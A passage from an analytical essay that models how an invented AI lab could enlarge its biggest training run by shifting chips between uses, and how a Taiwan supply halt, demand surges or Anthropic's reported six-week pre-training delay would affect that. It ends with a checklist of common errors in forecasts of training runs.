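The lab could also train for longer. Training for 180 days instead of 90 doubles the FLOP without taking chips from any other use. Dean's estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading company's run is twice the invented lab's maximum, mainly because Dean assumes eight months of training. But a longer run delays the model's release, and a rival may release a better one in the meantime.

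### The two weakest assumptions

A utilisation of 35% is optimistic because it is the top of Denain and Wu's range for pre-training, although they set that range low to suit the H800. At 15%, the bottom of the range, the full shift would yield 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than the first stage yields at 35%. Reinforcement learning also lowers average utilisation. If the chips spent half the run on it at 10% utilisation and half on pre-training at 35%, the full shift would yield 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

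The 7.4× figure holds at any level of utilisation, as long as it is the same for the small run and the large one. Utilisation may be lower for the large run, since faults interrupt larger jobs more often. If it fell from 35% to 25% as the run grew, the figure would drop to 5.3×.

The size of the present run is just as uncertain. OpenAI spent 9.6% of its research compute budget on final runs in 2024. For the invented lab, that would be an average of 48,000 H100e over the whole year. But a run lasts only 90 days, so the lab can use far more chips while it is under way. How many depends on how often it does such a run:

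| Equal final runs a year | H100e in each | Growth with the full shift | Months of ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195,000 | 3.8× | 12 |
| 2 | 97,000 | 7.6× | 18 |
| 4 | 49,000 | 15× | 24 |

The 100,000 chips in the example are therefore consistent with OpenAI's accounts if the lab does two large runs a year. The maximum is 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP in every row. The rows differ only in the starting point, and so in how much the largest run could surprise someone who extrapolates from past runs.

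Two other simplifications matter less. The example counts campus B's chips toward the run, but the run could still grow fivefold without them. The example also assumes that the lab has no idle chips, whereas Dean and Larsen count 7% of compute as idle in their illustration. Subtracting 7% lowers the maximum to about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### If new chips stopped coming from Taiwan

Because TSMC makes most of its AI chips in Taiwan, a war, blockade or earthquake there could stop the supply. This wouldn't affect labs immediately, because buyers always have chips they haven't installed. If shipments stopped at the start of 2027, buyers would own about 53 million H100e, with 33 to 42 million running. Installing the rest would raise the world's running compute by 26% to 61%. For a lab that got its proportional share, that would equal two to four months of growth at the fourfold rate.

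Some of those chips might never arrive. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before any cloud company receives them, and a server maker's stock could be stuck in Taiwan.

Once the last chips were running, the invented lab's fleet would stop growing. It could still make its final runs grow fourfold a year by moving compute from other uses:

| Months after the fleet stops growing | H100e the run needs | What the lab has given up |
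|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200,000 | A quarter of its other research |
| 12 | 400,000 | Three-quarters of its other research |
| 14 | 500,000 | All its other research |
| 17 | 740,000 | All its other research and all its direct customers |

Reallocation could therefore keep the largest run on trend for about 17 months, or 19 to 21 months counting the chips waiting for installation. For all but the last three of those months, the lab could keep its current customers by moving them to campus B, but it would have to refuse any growth in their demand.

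These months measure how long the lab could keep up the size of its largest run, but the rest of its work would suffer much sooner. After a year, the lab would have 100,000 H100e for experiments, compared with 1.6 million under normal growth. The run would be as large as planned, but far fewer experiments would have gone into its design.

Labs could also outbid other users for chips. The five largest labs had about 38% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, so taking all the rest would have increased their combined supply at most 2.6-fold. That would allow another eight months of growth, and probably less by 2027, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's supplies have been growing faster than the world's total.

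A six-month halt would therefore have little effect on the largest runs. In a three-year halt, a lab would run out of computing power to move into training before the halt ended. A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, and although TSMC's planned fabs in Arizona and Japan should open sooner, they would replace only part of the lost production. Progress would still continue once a lab had nothing left to move, but it would have to come from better methods. Epoch AI, discussing a slowdown in compute growth, says companies can still do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

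### If customers suddenly wanted more

If demand for the lab's models rose by 40%, serving would need 700,000 H100e instead of 500,000. The lab could take the extra 200,000 from its experiments, halving the computing power available for them, and leave the final training run alone. The current run would still get its 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and an outsider who tracked only released models would see no change for months.

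The jump would also shrink the largest training run the lab could do without dropping any customers. It would have only 300,000 chips available for training instead of 500,000, so the limit would fall from 1.35 × 10²⁷ FLOP to 8.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Some jumps in demand are too large to meet by reallocating chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. If the invented lab's serving compute had to grow as fast as Anthropic's revenue did in that quarter, the lab would need 1.7 million H100e for its customers alone, far more than its whole fleet. It would have to limit usage, raise prices or rent chips. Anthropic limited usage and then rented Colossus 1.

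Over a year or more, the effect on training can reverse. A site the size of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, would cover the 40% rise and leave 100,000 spare. Revenue from new customers also helps a lab outbid other companies for chips. A jump in demand is therefore reason to expect fewer experiments this quarter, but often a larger training run next year.

### If a lab postpones a training run

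Anthropic recently delayed pre-training of its next model until January at the earliest (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in an essay on slowing AI development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei puts the delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and no safety incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

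The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects a much smaller effect on AI progress. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland points out that Anthropic is delaying a pre-training run without stopping its research and development.

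The invented lab shows how much difference that can make. Suppose it postpones its final run by 42 days and lends the 100,000 chips to its experiments:

1. During the delay, the experiments gain 100,000 × 42 = 4.2 million chip-days.
2. To finish on the original date, the lab must fit 90 days of training into 48. That takes 187,500 chips.
3. It takes the extra 87,500 chips from experiments for 48 days, which costs them 87,500 × 48 = 4.2 million chip-days.

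By the original finishing date, the run and the experiments have each had as much compute as the lab first planned. If chips are perfectly interchangeable, starting six weeks late need not delay the model.

Real chips and people are less flexible. Researchers may not have good experiments ready for 100,000 extra chips, and a run on nearly twice as many chips may be less efficient. Anthropic may also choose not to catch up. The model would then arrive six weeks late, and the company's researchers would have to wait for a better assistant.

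How the invented lab uses the chips during the delay also matters. If it gave them to customers or safety research and still wanted to finish on time, its experiments would lose 4.2 million chip-days, or about ten days of its other research, and get nothing back. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) draws a similar distinction in an economic model of a lab. In that model, safety research postpones new capabilities if it takes compute from capability research, but doesn't change their timing if it takes compute from customers.

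Anthropic hasn't said what it is using the chips for. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pre-training one set of models and would now use the compute for post-training, as it would have done anyway. If so, it lost very little from the delay.

Rules that a lab can't get around by moving chips have larger estimated effects:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
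|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development |

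The first three estimates come from Lifland and the last from Dean and Larsen. A waiting period has more effect than a single postponed run because it applies again to each new model. But research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind, as Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A cap restricts a lab the most because it covers experiments and final runs together. In the invented lab, it would cut research compute from 500,000 H100e to at most 150,000.

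All these figures are model results with wide uncertainty. Most come from a group that wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, which gives it a reason to stress how little a voluntary delay achieves. But the chip-day calculation doesn't depend on the group's model, and it also points to a delay much shorter than six weeks. Amodei's "very substantial" can still be true of Anthropic's competitive position, since Anthropic could lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late.

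### A checklist for forecasts of training runs

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Counting every chip a lab pays for as a training chip | The forecaster subtracts nothing for chips that partners run or that suit only serving |
| Counting chips on order as running chips | The total comes from contracts or sales, with no allowance for installation |
| Counting idle chips as working chips | Research and serving add up to 100% of installed chips |
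| Counting rented chips twice | The same site appears in both the owner's total and the tenant's |
| Mixing number formats | The forecaster multiplies the 8-bit peak speed by a utilisation measured at 16 bits, which doubles the result |
| Treating a share of spending as a share of FLOP | The share comes from company accounts, and the forecaster doesn't adjust for differences in utilisation or chip prices |
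| Applying a yearly share to a single run | The forecaster doesn't state how long a run lasts or how many the lab does in a year |
| Treating a one-off shift as a growth rate | Training's share rises every year and would eventually pass 100% |
| Treating a postponed run as an equal delay to progress | The forecaster doesn't ask what the chips do in the meantime |
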